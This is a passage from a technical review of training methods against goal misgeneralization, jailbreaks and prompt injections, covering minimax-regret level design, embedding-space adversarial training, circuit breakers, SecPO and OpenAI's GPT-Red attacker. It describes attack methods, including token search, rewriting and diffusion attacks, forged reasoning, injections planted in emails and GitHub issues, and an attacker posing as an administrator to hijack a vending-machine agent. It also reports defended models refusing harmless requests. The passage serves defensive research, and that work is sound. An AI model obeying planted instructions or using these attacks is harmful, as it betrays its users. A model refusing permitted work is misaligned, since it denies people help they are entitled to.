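Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved two theorems about the maze example in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. If the share of worlds that separate the two goals is no larger than the training's margin of error, some policy that pursues the wrong goal counts as good enough by average reward. Minimax regret rules this out when the agent can see the whole maze, because some policy is then optimal in every maze and has a largest regret of 0. A policy whose largest regret is within ε of that has a regret of at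 most ε in each maze, and therefore on any mixture of mazes it might meet later. The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see everything that matters, since there may then be no policy that is optimal in every world.

### Searching for high-regret levels

A second program, called the level designer, searches for worlds where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. Domain randomisation amounts to a designer that chooses worlds at random. Regret is hard to measure because it depends on the best possible policy, which nobody has. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced regret-based level design. It trained a second agent and estimated regret from the gap between the two agents' rewards in the same world.

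Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two later methods. Both keep a store of 4,096 levels. The simpler one works in two alternating steps:

- It generates new levels at random, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest regret.
- It trains the agent on levels from the store and updates their estimates. A level drops out once the agent has mastered it and others have higher regret.

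The more advanced method also edits the levels it has just used for training, such as by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the edited versions in which regret is high. In the main experiments, these edits never moved the cheese relative to the corner, so they could produce a maze with displaced cheese only from a maze that already had it.

If such mazes come to make up half the store, the corner-seeking mouse's average reward in training falls from 0.99 to 0.50. This drop gives the ordinary learning algorithm a strong signal to change the mouse's behavior.

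The results mostly matched the theory. In the first task, the cheese was usually in the corner, and domain randomisation produced corner-seeking mice until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods produced cheese-seeking mice when that share was 1%, and some did so at lower shares. In a second task, the cheese usually sat on a dish, and the wrong goal was to go to the dish. Domain randomisation avoided this goal when the cheese was off the dish in 1% of training mazes, and the regret-based methods avoided it at lower shares.

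In the third, harder task, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and only the chests earned reward. Keys were scarce in most training mazes, so a mouse could do well by gathering every key it saw, but this wasted time in the test mazes, which had ten keys and three chests. The editing method did worse on this task than plain domain randomisation. It estimated the best possible reward in a maze by the highest reward the agent had ever earned there. If the agent had never done well in a maze, that estimate was too low, so the method underestimated the regret and the designer passed over mazes where the true regret was large.

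When Abdel Sadek and colleagues computed the best possible reward exactly, the editing method worked in all three tasks at every share above zero that they tested, down to one maze in 100,000. Exact computation is possible for a small maze but not for most real tasks, so the main practical obstacle is the quality of regret estimates. Regret-based training took only about twice as long as domain randomisation (80 minutes instead of 40 in the two cheese tasks), but some of the trained mice still couldn't handle particular cheese positions.

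### Worlds that the designers can't generate

The most serious objection to both domain randomisation and minimax regret is that they protect only within the space of worlds that the designers can generate. Automatic domain randomisation widened its own ranges, but people chose which settings to vary. The theorem about minimax regret covers any mixture of worlds in that space, but no worlds outside it. The regret-based methods also failed in the experiments with no displaced cheese.

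Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge a second condition, that the reward must be right in unusual worlds as well as ordinary ones. This was easy to ensure when the goal was to reach cheese, but for a household robot, a level designer may find exactly the strange situations that nobody considered when writing the reward.

One reply is to restrict the generator much less. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits to move the cheese anywhere, the editing method produced mice that sought the cheese, even though none of the original mazes had displaced cheese. They hadn't specified the wrong goal. The generator only had to be able to make a maze that exposed it, which is a much weaker requirement than listing every misleading pattern in advance.

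Open-ended level generation extends this to worlds that people haven't designed by hand. *SPADE* (2026) describes SIMA 2, an agent based on Google's Gemini model. SIMA 2 practises in 3D worlds generated by another model, Genie 3, while other models set its tasks and judge its success, and it has learned new skills in worlds it had never seen. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect such methods to improve along with AI, since a more capable system should be better at finding situations where an agent goes wrong.

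This is a reasonable hope, but the evidence so far concerns skills more than goals. Some generators choose levels by a different rule. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) favours levels with a high value of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate, because common estimates of regret are poor guides to what an agent can learn. The value is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. A maze where the corner-seeking mouse always fails would score zero, although the mouse's regret there is maximal, so a designer following this rule might skip the mazes that would correct the goal.

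Generated worlds also make the reward harder to trust. If a model generates the task and scores the result, its scores may contain the same error as the agent's goal. For example, moving the coin helps correct the agent's goal only if the agent is still rewarded for reaching the coin.

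## Language models trained to withstand jailbreaks

Chatbot users write strange prompts unasked, and some of them want to jailbreak the model, whereas a maze designer has to create the strange situations in which an agent might go wrong. Adversarial training looks like the natural defence against jailbreaks. Image classifiers became much harder to fool when each training step included a search for the version of each picture they handled worst, and developers could in principle do the same with prompts.

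Searching for attacks is slower with text than with images. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can't change a token by 3% as they can a colour value. The attacker can use the gradient to pick promising replacements, but still has to run the model to find out whether they work. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe one standard attack, which improves a string of 20 tokens over 500 steps and tries 512 candidates at each step. That takes about 256,000 runs of the model, while the search in the CIFAR-10 training loop took seven steps.

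A small change to a picture of a cat leaves it a picture of a cat, so its label stays the same. A jailbreak may share no words with the plain request, and sometimes translating the request or changing its tense is enough. The set of prompts to search therefore has no limit like ε, which bounds the size of a change to an image. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) instead define the goal by the model's output, which should avoid harmful text whatever the prompt.

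### Attacking the vectors behind the words

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can change by any amount. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues attack the embeddings instead of the words. Their method, continuous adversarial training, uses harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal.

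1. Take a batch of harmful requests and look up the embedding of every token.
2. Add a small vector to each embedding, and adjust these vectors over ten gradient steps to make the harmful answer more likely. Their length can't exceed a limit of roughly 5–10% of the size of a typical embedding.
3. With the added vectors in place, update the model's parameters to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
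4. Train on ordinary conversations as well, so that the model stays helpful.

The loss for steps 3 and 4 is

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u),$$

where $x$ is the harmful request, $\delta$ the added vectors, $y$ the refusal, $\hat y$ the harmful answer, and $(x_u,y_u)$ an ordinary question with a good answer. Without the last term, a model can do very well by refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues also stop rewarding the first two terms beyond a cut-off, because the probability of the harmful answer can go on shrinking forever.

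An earlier method, R2D2, ran the token search during training, and each update took 1,568 seconds on one data-centre chip. Continuous training took 3.2 seconds per update, and the whole run needed at least 299 times less computation than R2D2's.

Nobody can type an altered embedding, since it corresponds to no token, so the protection has to carry over to real text, and it largely did. Across versions of one two-billion-parameter model, resistance to embedding attacks and resistance to the token search correlated at 0.99, and the same fine-tuning without the attack step did not improve robustness. But two of the five models remained vulnerable to an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. A related method, latent adversarial training, adds its vectors deeper in the network, to the signals passing between layers.

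Training can also tie refusal to a request's grammar instead of its harmfulness, much as classifiers trained on Waterbirds can rely on the background instead of the bird. Most of the harmful requests in the R2D2 model's training data were blunt commands, and the model refused "Tell me a story" but told one when asked politely. Polite phrasing also got it to answer harmful requests.

### Derailing the harmful answer

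Circuit breakers avoid searching for attacks at all. The idea behind *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) is that prompts vary endlessly, but a model that gives harmful instructions has to represent those instructions internally. Training therefore disrupts the internal states that go with harmful answers. Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, write the penalty for a harmful answer as

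$$\sum_{\ell}\max\left(0,\ \cos\left(r_\ell,\,r_\ell^{0}\right)\right),$$

where $r_\ell$ is the model's internal state at layer $\ell$ as it processes the answer, and $r_\ell^{0}$ is the state of a frozen copy of the original model. The cosine is 1 when the two states point the same way, as they do at the start of training, and 0 when they are at right angles. Pushing it to 0 leaves the later layers without the signals they used to build the harmful answer. On ordinary text and on refusals, a second term penalises any movement away from the original states. Leaving the refusals out of that second term made the model more robust but less capable.

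Circuit breakers did well in their first tests. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported that a few simple changes to the embedding attack broke the defended models 100% of the time, so the original claim of robustness to embedding attacks was too strong. An attacker needs the model's parameters to do this, and Schwinn acknowledged that the result might not apply to typed prompts.

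### Counting a request as broken if any attack works

How robust continuous training seems depends on the attack. When Llama3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, was trained this way, the token search succeeded on 7.5% of harmful requests and the rewriting attack on 70%. Because a real attacker can try both, *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds.

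Their training method combines real text with altered embeddings. In about half of the batches, it first uses one of 40 strategies to replace the harmful request with a persuasive paraphrase, then searches for the worst embedding vectors around that paraphrase, so the search starts from embeddings that typed text can produce. One version also adds some examples from the token search. The table gives results on Llama3-8B. Its last column shows the share of 250 harmless requests from the XSTest benchmark that the model answered.

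| Training | Token search | Rewriting attack | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Continuous | 7.5% | 70.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Latent, released model | 0.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 63.6% |
| Paraphrases only | 52.5% | 22.5% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| MixAT | 22.5% | 2.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| MixAT with token search | 2.5% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 47.6% |

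Dékány and colleagues summarise their results as under 20% for MixAT and over 50% for earlier defences. This is a little generous, since plain MixAT scores 25% here and the released latent model scores 40%, though the one they trained themselves with its public code did worse, at 67.5%. On three other models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, plain MixAT scored between 7.5% and 15%. All these percentages come from 40 requests, so a score of 15% could plausibly reflect a true rate between 7% and 29%.

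The last column shows the more serious problem, excessive refusal, which XSTest measures with harmless requests such as how to kill a process on a computer. The undefended model answered nearly all of them, while MixAT refused 60%. This barely affects scores on exam-style tests, because a model can pick the right multiple-choice answer and still refuse to answer people's questions. Developers can reduce the effect after training because MixAT stores its changes as a separate set of parameters. On a seven-billion-parameter model, applying them at somewhat less than full strength kept much of the robustness with little loss of utility.

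MixAT also directly tests whether attacks need to be updated as the model changes during training. When Dékány and colleagues generated every training attack in advance against the original model, the any-attack success rate rose from 25% to 52.5% on Llama3-8B and from 12.5% to 25% on the seven-billion-parameter model.

### One more attack on the list

An any-attack score depends on which attacks it includes. Hu and colleagues tested the stronger version of MixAT on 100 harmful requests, and four familiar kinds of attack each succeeded on 4% or fewer. A newer attack, which uses a diffusion language model, succeeded on 77% by itself. Ordinary language models write from left to right, but a diffusion model can fill in any part of a text, so an attacker can start with the harmful answer and have the model produce prompts likely to come before it.

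Hu and colleagues blame the training data, because a few hundred prompts leave most of natural language uncovered, even though continuous training searches thoroughly around each one. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training, uses the diffusion model to generate 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful answers, keeps the 16 most effective for each answer, and runs the embedding search around those. They prove that if the generated prompts differ from natural ones by at most $\varepsilon$ on average (in total variation, a standard distance between distributions), and no loss exceeds $M$, then the average worst-case loss on generated prompts is within $2M\varepsilon$ of its value on natural ones. Nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ for real language, so the theorem motivates the method but can't be used to certify that a model is robust.

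The any-attack success rate fell to 36% on Llama3-8B, and to 18% on a 14-billion-parameter model where MixAT's rate was 75%. Both the generated prompts and the embedding search were necessary. Without the embedding search, an attack that makes many random edits to the request still succeeded 88% of the time. Training on the 16 most effective prompts for each answer gave 78% robustness to the diffusion attack, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective.

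Much of this advantage comes from one attack, and the new method was trained on prompts from the same kind of generator as that attack uses. Against the token search and the rewriting attack on Llama3-8B, the new method did slightly worse than MixAT (8% on each, compared with 4% and 3%). The experiment is therefore convincing evidence that MixAT had a large gap, but weaker evidence that the new method has no comparable gap elsewhere. Excessive refusal didn't improve. By Hu and colleagues' scoring, which is stricter than the one in *MixAT*, compliance with harmless requests fell from 66% to 46% on Llama3-8B and from 75% to 46% on the larger model.

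### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In an October 2025 paper, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections, tailoring their attacks to each defence and putting substantial resources into breaking it. Earlier evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of old attacks or a generic search with limited resources.

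All of their attacks follow the same loop of proposing prompts, scoring the results, selecting the best, and using them to improve the next proposals. They ran this loop in four ways.

- The gradient version is the token search. Nasr and colleagues consider it unreliable for language models.
- In the reinforcement learning version, a second language model writes the attacks and trains on its own successes.
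- The search version keeps a population of prompts, and a language model suggests mutations of the best ones.
- More than 500 people took part in an online competition to break some of the defences by hand.

For each defence, they picked the attack they expected to work best, and they checked the successes by hand because automatic judges can be fooled too. The table gives the best automated result.

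| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Puts markers around trusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupts harmful internal states | 100% |
| StruQ | Fine-tunes the model to ignore planted instructions | 100% |
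| Meta-SecAlign | Same aim, tested on agents | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors that screen text | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Another detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret word | Bypassed in every test |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and compares the actions | 95% |

Changing the attacker made attacks succeed much more often. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of a standard set of attacks, and Meta-SecAlign 2%. MELON relies partly on the attacker not knowing how it works, but the automated search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it. On a subset of the tasks, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded on every task.

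The result resembles that of the 2018 study in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated seven of nine defences for image classifiers, and Nasr and colleagues draw a similar lesson. They argue that training against a fixed set of attacks has never generalised. In their view, only methods that optimise new attacks during training have produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack covered by the search.

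The evidence they cite for this comes from image classifiers. None of the 12 defences was continuous training, latent training or MixAT, so the study doesn't test the positive half of the claim on language models. The MixAT experiment with attacks generated in advance supports it, since robustness dropped sharply. Circuit breakers are a less clear example than the other two trained defences, because the method trains the model mainly on a fixed collection of harmful answers rather than on attacks.

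A developer might also object that a defence can be useful even if a determined attacker gets past it. Nasr and colleagues accept this for detectors, which need few resources to stop unsophisticated attacks. But they tested whether each defence could be broken and didn't measure how much harder it made an attack. They don't think a defence provides real security if an attacker can break it with a day of computation on a cluster of chips.

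### Defences that face a trained attacker

In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) tested their defence against attackers trained on the finished version of it. They used five reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The model already refuses the plain version of a harmful request, so the training only needs to make it treat the disguised version the same way.

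Each training pair consists of a plain request and a jailbreak version of it. The two prompts may have no words in common, but both end with the same few tokens, about six, that mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. At those positions, training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\left\lVert h_\theta(p_{\text{jailbreak}})[\ell,t]-h_{0}(p_{\text{plain}})[\ell,t]\right\rVert^{2},$$

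where $h[\ell,t]$ is the internal state at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_0$ belongs to a frozen copy of the original model. By the time the model begins to reason, its state should be what the plain request would have produced. Training used only about 100 pairs per model, along with 100 harmless instructions to limit side effects.

Shah and colleagues compared this with training the model to write out the response it gives to the plain request. They trained a new attacker against each defended model by reinforcement learning and gave it 40 attempts at each harmful request. The first three numerical columns show the share of requests on which at least one attempt worked. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam.

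| Model | Undefended | Trained on responses | Trained on internal states | MMLU before and after internal-state training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 83.1%, 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | 80.3%, 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | 60.9%, 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | 69.6%, 66.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% | 75.9%, 70.1% |

Training on internal states may work better than training on responses because the model decides to refuse before it starts reasoning. In a further experiment, Shah and colleagues replaced the defended model's chain of thought with one in which the undefended model had already decided to comply. Models trained on internal states still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those trained on responses followed the supplied reasoning.

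These results challenge Nasr and colleagues' argument, because the 100 jailbreaks were fixed in advance and training didn't search for new ones. The results may not hold up against stronger attacks. Each attacker practised on only 15 requests, for about 1,800 attempts in total, and an attacker that is almost always refused gets little reward to learn from. The Go attackers had the same difficulty and needed a series of weaker opponents to get started. Shah and colleagues also didn't test attackers who can compute gradients through the model. When the same method was used to defend against prompt injection, adaptive attacks still succeeded between 37% and nearly 100% of the time. Exam scores also fell by 2.7 to 7.9 points, not counting any excessive refusal.

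Simko and colleagues assume that some attacks will succeed and try to make the resulting answers less useful to the attacker. They had an uncensored model write "honeypots", answers that look harmful but contain no workable instructions. Four common automatic judges flagged 84–95% of the honeypots as harmful, almost as high a rate as for genuinely harmful answers. But on a scale from 0 to 4, human raters scored the practical usefulness of the honeypots at 1.5 and that of the genuinely harmful answers at 3.4.

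Training makes both kinds of answer less likely, and adds a term that ranks the honeypot above the harmful answer:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left(s(y_{\text{honeypot}})-s(y_{\text{harmful}})-m\right)\right).$$

Here $s$ is the average log-probability per token, $m$ is a required margin, $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds, and $\sigma$ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1, as in the formula for human comparisons of two clips. Simko and colleagues added this loss to circuit breakers and to a simpler defence on two eight-billion-parameter models, then tested them with embedding attacks and a trained attacker. The attacks' success rate, averaged across four judges, fell in seven of the eight settings. It rose from 47.4% to 54.6% for circuit breakers on Llama-3 against the trained attacker.

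Even with honeypots, the trained attacker's average success rate stayed between 53% and 60%, but the answers it got were worse. On Qwen-3 8B with circuit breakers, human raters' score for usefulness fell from 1.95 to 0.84. Ordinary accuracy dropped by at most about 1.5 points, though this is again little evidence about refusals. Honeypots gave weaker protection, and didn't consistently help, against an attacker who can adjust the model's inputs directly using examples of workable instructions.

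### More computation on both sides

Most of these experiments use models far smaller than the leading ones, so it matters how the balance between attack and defense changes with scale. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2024) varied model size, the attacker's computation and the number of rounds of adversarial training. Without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. Attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's computation, even against adversarially trained models.

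At the sizes they studied, the attacker had the advantage because attack success went up when both sides doubled their computation. When the defender doubled its computation, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own. If the attacker's computation only had to grow as the square root of the defender's, for example, a defender who used four times as much would force the attacker to use just twice as much.

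Size did help when combined with adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to become robust, although each example took more compute. They were also often more robust to a kind of attack they hadn't been trained on. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, but Howe and colleagues' results don't establish whether that advantage disappears at the size of the largest models of 2026.

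Making a model larger is a poor substitute for training it to withstand jailbreaks. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured the computation needed to jailbreak models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters from one family. Attacks on the larger models took more computation, but the models were not correspondingly harder to jailbreak. Part of the increase comes from the extra computation needed to run a larger model, which the developer also has to supply for every ordinary request.

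## Language model agents trained to ignore planted instructions

A chatbot can refuse a jailbreak because the person asking is the attacker. Refusing doesn't work against a prompt injection hidden in an email, because the user has asked for something legitimate, such as a summary of the week's mail. The agent has to ignore the planted instruction, read the rest of the email and finish the job. If it stops whenever it sees something suspicious, anyone who can send it an email can prevent it from finishing the user's task.

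Agents can also do more damage than chatbots. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that clicks and types in the user's browser, which makes it a more valuable target. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) recounts a real incident in which an attacker opened an issue with a specially written title on the code-sharing site GitHub. A coding agent read the title and ran the attacker's code.

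### Ranking the sources of instructions

The instruction hierarchy ranks everything a model reads by the authority of its source. The system message, which sets the model's basic rules, comes first, followed by messages from the developer who built the product, then messages from the user. Web pages, emails, files and other results from tools come last. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority.

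The agent can still use facts from a tool's output. If the user asks it to pay the invoice in the latest email, it can take the amount and account number from that email. If the email also contains a request for a copy of the user's inbox, the agent should ignore it, because the user never asked for that.

Attackers can break the hierarchy at two levels. In a direct prompt injection, a user tries to override the developer or the system message, for instance to extract a password the model should keep secret. In an indirect injection, a third party plants instructions in material the agent reads.

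Software can label the source of each message but can't make the model follow the ranking of sources. The model receives all the messages as one long string, with special markers between them. A well-written program prevents planted text from containing a real marker, but the text can still imitate a message from someone else, so the model has to learn in training not to treat it as one.

### Preferring the answer to the user's task

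StruQ, an early method, gives untrusted data its own message type and fine-tunes the model on examples with planted instructions. This training raises the probability of the right answer to the user's request. SecAlign and its later version, Meta-SecAlign, also lower the probability of the answer the attacker wants. According to Chen and colleagues, Meta-SecAlign builds its training examples without human labelling.

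1. Take an ordinary request that comes with some data, such as a review to summarise.
2. Pick an unrelated request and insert it at the start or end of the data, using a fixed template.
3. Have the original model answer the user's request without the insertion. This is the preferred answer, $y_w$.
4. Have the original model answer the inserted request alone. This is the rejected answer, $y_l$.

The model then trains on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which pursues the same goal as a reward model with a KL penalty but needs no separate reward model. It first measures how much likelier an answer $y$ has become since training began:

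$$g(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{inj}})-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x_{\text{inj}}).$$

Here $x_{\text{inj}}$ is the prompt with the injection, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original. The loss compares this gain for the two answers:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big).$$

The symbols $\sigma$ and $\beta$ have the same meaning as in the honeypot loss, and Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely, and the rejected answer less likely, than under the original model.

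Meta-SecAlign resists fixed attacks well. On a 27-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues found that at least one of six standard attack templates worked in only 2.9% of test cases. But attackers who adapted their injections succeeded in more than 90% of cases, which agrees with the study of 12 defences described earlier.

Gong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *LOCALALIGN*, blame the choice of rejected answers. In one example, the user asks whether it is true or false that the forecast is for sun, and the right answer is "True". Meta-SecAlign might plant a multiplication problem, which makes "98" the rejected answer. The model can learn to reject "98" because it has nothing to do with the question, but a real attacker may want an answer much closer to the right one, such as getting a shopping assistant to recommend Product 3 instead of Product 1.

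LocalAlign therefore has a language model write planted instructions whose answers are wrong but close, such as "False" in the forecast example, and gives the closest ones more weight in training. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, this cut the success rate of hand-written attacks from 45.0% with Meta-SecAlign to 7.0%, and that of versions adapted to the defence from 56.0% to 9.0%. Gong and colleagues also tested the token search, but they didn't test an attacker trained by reinforcement learning or long searches in which a language model keeps rewriting the injection, both of which broke Meta-SecAlign on most test cases.

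### Comparing with a model that never saw the injection

Chen and colleagues found a problem in the DPO loss. It measures progress against the original model's behaviour on the injected prompt, and the original model is easy to hijack. Like a KL penalty, this comparison keeps the new model close to the original on the prompts where it should change.

Their replacement, SecPO, makes one change. It measures progress against the original model's behaviour on the clean prompt, $x_{\text{clean}}$:

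$$g(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{inj}})-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x_{\text{clean}}).$$

The rest of the loss stays the same.

An ideal agent would respond to an injected prompt as if the injection weren't there, and would otherwise behave like the original model. Nobody has such an agent, but the developer can easily compute how it would behave on the training examples by running the original model on each prompt without the injection. The developer has both versions of each prompt because the training program inserted the injection.

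Invented numbers can illustrate how much this changes. Each is the logarithm of an answer's probability, so a number closer to zero means a more likely answer.

| | User's answer | Planted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, clean prompt | −20 | −100 |
| Original model, injected prompt | −60 | −20 |
| Model partway through training, injected prompt | −40 | −60 |

The half-trained model already assigns a higher probability to the user's answer than to the injected one. With DPO, the input to $\sigma$ in the loss, $\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]$, is 0.1 × [(−40 + 60) − (−60 + 20)] = 6. The size of the next training step is proportional to $\sigma$ of minus this number, about 0.002, so training on this example has almost stopped. With SecPO, the input is 0.1 × [(−40 + 20) − (−60 + 100)] = −6, and the step is proportional to 0.998. SecPO's step is about 400 times larger because the model is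 still far from ignoring the injection completely.

The DPO and SecPO losses push the model in the same direction on each example, but SecPO puts more weight on the examples where the injection most influenced the original model. On identical data, DPO lowered the log-probability of the planted answers to about −400 and SecPO lowered it to about −700.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the fixed templates with adversarial training. For each example, one language model proposes eight injections, the model in training responds to them, and another language model scores how closely each response followed the injection. The best injection becomes the starting point for the next round. After 30 rounds, the best of the 240 attempts is used for training. This took 18 hours on 16 data-centre chips for a model with eight billion parameters. They also tried altering embeddings, a search method that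 needs less computation and had helped against jailbreaks, but it wasn't effective against injections.

The table gives attack success rates on Qwen3.6-27B. The first three rows cover ordinary text tasks, and the last two cover agents that call tools.

| Attack | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search, 800 tries | 100.0% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
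| Tree search, 800 tries | 100.0% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| Attacker trained on the finished model, 10 tries | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| Genetic search on AgentDojo, 800 tries | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Fixed strong attacks on DTaP | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

The highest attack success rate on the text tasks fell from 94.0% to 13.3%, although those two figures come from different attacks. Neither the test attacks nor the agent tasks appeared in training. The average score on six tests of ordinary ability was 88.9% before training and 89.1% after, so the model didn't become more resistant by refusing ordinary tasks or losing the ability to do them. On AgentDojo, the attacker succeeded on seven of 80 tasks, and the true rate could plausibly be between 4% and 17%.

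Adversarial training reduced attack success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the attack, and the new loss reduced them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

Training for the 27-billion-parameter model also reused injections that the search had found against the smaller model. Against jailbreaks, training on attacks prepared in advance had given much weaker protection than updating the attacks during training. Here, injections found against one model worked well for training another, but Chen and colleagues didn't run the full search on the larger model, so nobody knows how much better that would have been.

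For comparison, they measured a 20.8% attack success rate on DTaP for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and quoted 8.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough because the three models ran inside different agent programs, but a fairly small open model with this training seems to be in the same range as the commercial ones. All these results assume that the agent knows which text is untrusted. The method doesn't help if an attacker gets into an account that the user has marked as trusted.

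### An attacker that trains against many defenders

Chen and colleagues didn't train an attacker by reinforcement learning alongside the model, because they considered this almost infeasible outside the big AI companies. OpenAI trained such an attacker on a very large scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe how it learned to write prompt injections, and to a lesser extent jailbreaks, against other models that were learning to resist them. OpenAI's July announcement, also cited as *GPT-Red* (2026), explains that one reason for the project was that the company's latest models had already reached the top of the usual robustness tests, so these could no longer reveal weaknesses.

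The threat model limits GPT-Red to what a realistic outsider might control. For an indirect injection, it can change one tool result, such as an email or a search result, or a few unimportant files, but not the user's instruction files. It usually has access to the user's latest message and the text it is about to replace, and it can send the defender a limited number of trial attacks. After a trial, it sometimes gets a full record of what the defender did, often with the probabilities the defender assigned to each token. Most real attackers wouldn't get those probabilities.

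GPT-Red writes a draft attack to a file, submits it, and edits the file based on the response. It can also write a program that tests many variants at once. In one exercise, it obtained a secret PIN by submitting questions that each ruled out some of the remaining numbers. Using an untrained attacker, Wallace and colleagues found that this kind of revision succeeded more often than the same number of independent attempts, especially with many attempts.

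One round of self-play goes as follows.

1. The training program picks a task, the files that go with it, and one of the defenders.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what it must achieve, such as deleting a directory or sending a password to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defender and submits a final one. The program discards the trial runs.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing text that an outsider couldn't reach. GPT-Red gets zero reward for these.
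5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The program scores both sides.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The rewards are usually asymmetric. GPT-Red, the attacker, receives a reward if its attack achieves its goal. The defender receives one only if it resists the attack and completes the user's task. If the defender abandons the task in response to the attack, neither side receives a reward.

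In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders that were robust to different attacks, so it had to probe each one for its particular weakness. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks found against one often failed against the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each defender.

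The attacker's success rate dropped each time the defender learned to stop one type of attack, then recovered as the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were better against nearly every version of the defender, including old ones. Defenders trained in this contest were more robust than those trained against a fixed attacker, even one that could revise its attacks.

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call its training the largest documented safety training run. The Go researchers could run only nine rounds of new attackers and blamed this for some of their defence's weakness.

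The resulting attacker also worked outside its training environment. An AI agent ran a vending machine business in OpenAI's office, and the attacker practised on a simulation of it before attacking the real agent by posing as an administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

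### How GPT-5.6 did, and who wrote the tests

OpenAI mixed GPT-Red's attacks into the ordinary training of GPT-5.6. The table sorts the main tests by who produced the attacks.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Forged reasoning | An attacker OpenAI trained for this purpose | Resisted 95.9% (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | OpenAI's automated attackers | Resisted from just over 50% to 89% |
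| New attacks in scenarios from a public competition | GPT-Red, with trial runs against each model | Under 4% succeeded |
| Original attacks from that competition | People | Resisted all of them |

Forged reasoning is text that imitates the model's own chain of thought, so that the model mistakes a planted decision for one it has already made. The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% is the most striking result, but it shows little about the effect of GPT-Red alone, because GPT-5.1 was several versions older and OpenAI had used earlier attackers of the same kind for every model since GPT-5.2. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in OpenAI's comparison with a more recent model, GPT-5.6 failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct injections.

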